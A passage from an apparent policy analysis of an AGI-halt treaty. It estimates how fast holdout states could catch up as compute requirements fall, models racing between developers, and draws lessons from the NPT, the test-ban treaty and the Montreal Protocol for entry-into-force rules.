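The number of capable holdouts therefore depends on how long the treaty has to last. Suppose twelve states stay outside, one with 10% of the required compute, one with 1% and ten with 0.1% each. None is capable at first, but one would be after 2.1 years, two after 4.2 years and all twelve after 6.3 years. If the ten smallest pooled their chips, they could become capable in 4.2 years. A project that needed three years for alignment would face one capable holdout from this group, while a halt meant to last decades would eventually face all twelve.

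*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) has the newest estimate of how fast compute requirements fall. It pools four earlier estimates to get a 2.5-fold fall per year, with a range of about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. But the main estimate of the four concerns the compute used to run AI, and a holdout first has to train it. For training, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold per year, based on a 2024 study.

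Estimates that cover recent models are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. This includes gains from post-training, the further training that turns a basic language model into a useful assistant or a better reasoner. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher expects about 20-fold a year for developers matching a capability level that others have already reached, with an 80% range of twofold to 200-fold.

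Tenfold a year seems a better guess than 2.5-fold for a holdout that is catching up with an active frontier, because it can distil other developers' models as well as use their algorithms. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the original's abilities for 3% of the training compute. At tenfold a year, a holdout with 1% of the required compute needs two years. Across Epoch AI's range, it needs between 1.2 and 6.6 years.

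If the holdout's own compute changes by a factor of g each year, the formula becomes ln(1/f) / (ln r + ln g). The table gives the number of years for holdouts that start with different shares of the required compute.

| Assumption | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement falls 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Requirement falls threefold a year | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Requirement falls tenfold a year | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
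| Requirement falls 20-fold a year | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Threefold, and the holdout's compute doubles every year | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Threefold, and its compute doubles every three years | 1.7 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Threefold, and its compute halves every three years | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Efficiency improves only 9% a year | 26 | 51 | 77 |

The last row is an extreme case of what might happen if the frontier stopped. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained older designs with and without later improvements. They found that most of the measured gains came from changes that save more compute as models get larger, mainly the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. According to Tadepalli, gains that did not depend on scale were only about 2.6-fold between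 2012 and 2023, or 9% a year.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that measured algorithmic progress would have been much smaller if training runs had not grown. A halt would stop that growth among members, and a small holdout would benefit less from algorithmic progress than the formula suggests. In the experiments, the transformer was about six times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger.

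Planning on having 26 years would be unwise. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI notes that they left out post-training. It adds that models improved in the year before its February 2026 article without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data can drive progress by itself.

Progress could also speed up. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, AI that does AI research keeps accelerating its own progress with no extra compute or human researchers, though Tadepalli warns that this is not a forecast. If progress did accelerate this way, the yearly fall would keep growing and the times in the table would be too long.

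A state could become dangerous immediately if it obtained a stolen or published model. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If such a model could automate AI research, a country with no large data centre could use it to find better algorithms. The formula therefore applies only while dangerous models do not yet exist or their owners can keep them secure.

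### Why a second capable holdout is worse than the first

Two equally dangerous holdouts that ignored each other would be slightly less than twice as dangerous as one. If each had a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be 51%. In practice, each would notice the other and probably speed up.

Gan's model of competing AI companies shows how large this effect might be. Each company chooses what share of its compute to devote to making AI more capable, and finishing earlier makes it more likely to win a commercial prize. The total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies, so any extra risk in the table comes from companies behaving differently when they have more rivals.

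| Developers | Share of compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan gives the figures in the first row for several companies under a common rule, but the same equation applies to a company with no rivals. A lone company has nobody to beat and bears all the danger that its speed creates. With two companies, each takes only half of the danger into account and can also take the prize from the other. The first rival raises the risk almost ninefold. Later rivals add less, partly because the companies are soon spending nearly all their compute on research.

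States might not respond as strongly. Gan set the importance of finishing early so that three companies would race at an assumed speed, and a government may have different reasons to race. A lone holdout would also be this patient only if it expected the treaty's members not to restart. The comparison therefore fits a long halt better than a project that plans to restart within a year.

Gan also tries a version in which each new developer brings its own danger. Beyond three developers, each has less incentive to race, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what is at stake and is harder to win. But in Gan's calculations, overall risk still rises with every developer up to five. Armstrong and colleagues likewise found that extra teams nearly always add risk.

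An older model, from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), suggests that two racers are enough to create the problem. Han and colleagues studied developers who could move faster by ignoring safety, at the risk of a disaster that wiped out their gains. They assumed that developers copy whatever strategy is working best for others. If ignoring safety makes development 1.5 times as fast and the race is short, everyone is better off being careful if the risk of disaster exceeds 33%. But careless development still spreads unless the risk exceeds 78%. They report similar results with more than two developers.

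A second holdout would also make the first harder to persuade. A lone holdout could end the race by stopping, but if there were two, each would want the other to stop first. The members would then have to arrange a deal between two states that had rejected their treaty. If one holdout moved past the point where the members had halted, the other could copy its work, bringing back some of the diffusion that a halt is meant to remove.

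### What three treaties could tolerate

Under Article IX, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by only the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and 40 other states to take effect. It entered into force in 1970, although France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992. It has remained in force despite North Korea's withdrawal and the refusal of India, Pakistan and Israel to join.

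The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived because each new nuclear state made the world more dangerous without making everyone else's restraint pointless. Japan and Germany, for example, still had good reasons not to build bombs. The treaty's low threshold for entry into force also let it start early and add members later. An AGI treaty could likewise start without states that are far from the frontier of AI development, but not without a major AI power, because one misaligned AGI might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

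At the other extreme, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states have all ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Thirty years after the negotiations, the treaty is still not in force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

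Choosing states by their capabilities was sensible, but having a reactor was too broad a test. The list includes Peru and Bangladesh, which had research reactors but no weapons programme. The rule gave each of the 44 states a veto, which made the treaty itself a weakest-link good.

Although the test ban has not entered into force, it has still led to monitoring and a norm against testing. Its preparatory organisation runs a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions, and in the 25 years after 1998 North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test. AI Impacts suggests that a similar taboo might form around superintelligence if every capable state understood the danger. A taboo would be useful while states waited for a treaty, but secret development would be much harder to detect than an underground explosion.

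Under Article 16, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1986. It took effect at the start of 1989. Members then stopped importing the chemicals from non-members, and later stopped exporting to them. As more countries joined, those outside lost more of their markets and suppliers. From 1990 a fund helped poorer countries with the cost of complying, and China and India joined over the next two years. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

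Trade limits do not always have this effect. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, argue that linking trade to a public good creates, at best, a coordination game, in which a country's best choice depends on what it expects others to do. If most large economies join, the rest have good reason to follow, but if few do, the members mostly cut themselves off from trade.

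An AGI treaty could use trade limits to persuade middle powers to join, because they need foreign chips. These states would take some years to become dangerous, so bringing them in early would prevent later problems. The limits would be less effective on a state already close to AGI. A government that wanted AGI for military dominance would have no substitute for it, unlike the countries that gave up ozone-depleting chemicals, which could buy replacements.

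### Who would have to join before the limits applied?

A threshold based on compute would follow the Montreal Protocol's example, but the Protocol's two-thirds rule would not work for AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute, so it could meet that threshold and bring the treaty into force alone. At present shares, the threshold would have to be above 85% to require both the United States and China. That figure may not hold, because estimates of China's share vary and the true share will change.

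It would be simpler to name the states whose membership is essential. A treaty could say that no state has to stop development until both the United States and China have joined. Either could then ratify first without letting the other overtake it. This would suit the halt that Scher and colleagues propose.

Each state added to the list of those that must join makes the treaty less likely to take effect. If each listed state had a 90% chance of joining and decided independently, a treaty that required two states would have an 81% chance of entering into force. The chance would be 59% with five states and 1% with 44. Governments influence one another, so the true odds for a long list would probably be better. Even so, the list should include only states that could reach a dangerous level of AI during the treaty's intended lifetime.

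The catch-up formula can identify those states. For a treaty that has to last T years, a holdout is dangerous if its share of the required compute is more than:

1 / rᵀ

For a three-year treaty, this cutoff is 3.7% if the requirement falls threefold a year and 0.1% if it falls tenfold. For a ten-year treaty, it is below 0.002% even at the slower rate. No list of named states could include every state above that level. A long halt would also depend on its research restrictions and chip controls.

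Blomquist and colleagues give some reason to think a short list could work. Great powers may have enough resources, and gain enough from safety, to provide it whatever other countries do. The economist Mancur Olson called such actors a "privileged group". But Blomquist and colleagues also warn that great powers acting without coordination could make racing worse, and that safety rules could entrench existing inequalities between countries. States left off the list would have less influence over the treaty, so its founders might have to offer them more in return for joining.

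A rule that makes everyone wait for the last named state to join also lets all the others keep building until then, and some may hurry to get as far as possible before the limits apply. Barnett classes algorithmic progress and the development of catastrophically dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse. If a treaty took ten years to enter into force, there might be little left for it to control.

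Some obligations should therefore begin at signature. States could start to locate their chips, track new ones and report large training runs without giving up any frontier development. The test-ban treaty's monitoring network is a precedent. Members of a joint project could also pool their researchers and data centres before both major powers had joined, as long as they did not have to begin a long pause. States that agreed to a halt could do less in the meantime, because their main obligation would be to stop frontier development.

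The list would need regular review as more states acquired chips. But the limits should stay in force even if a newly added state has not agreed to join. Otherwise, any newly capable country could end the treaty by refusing to sign.
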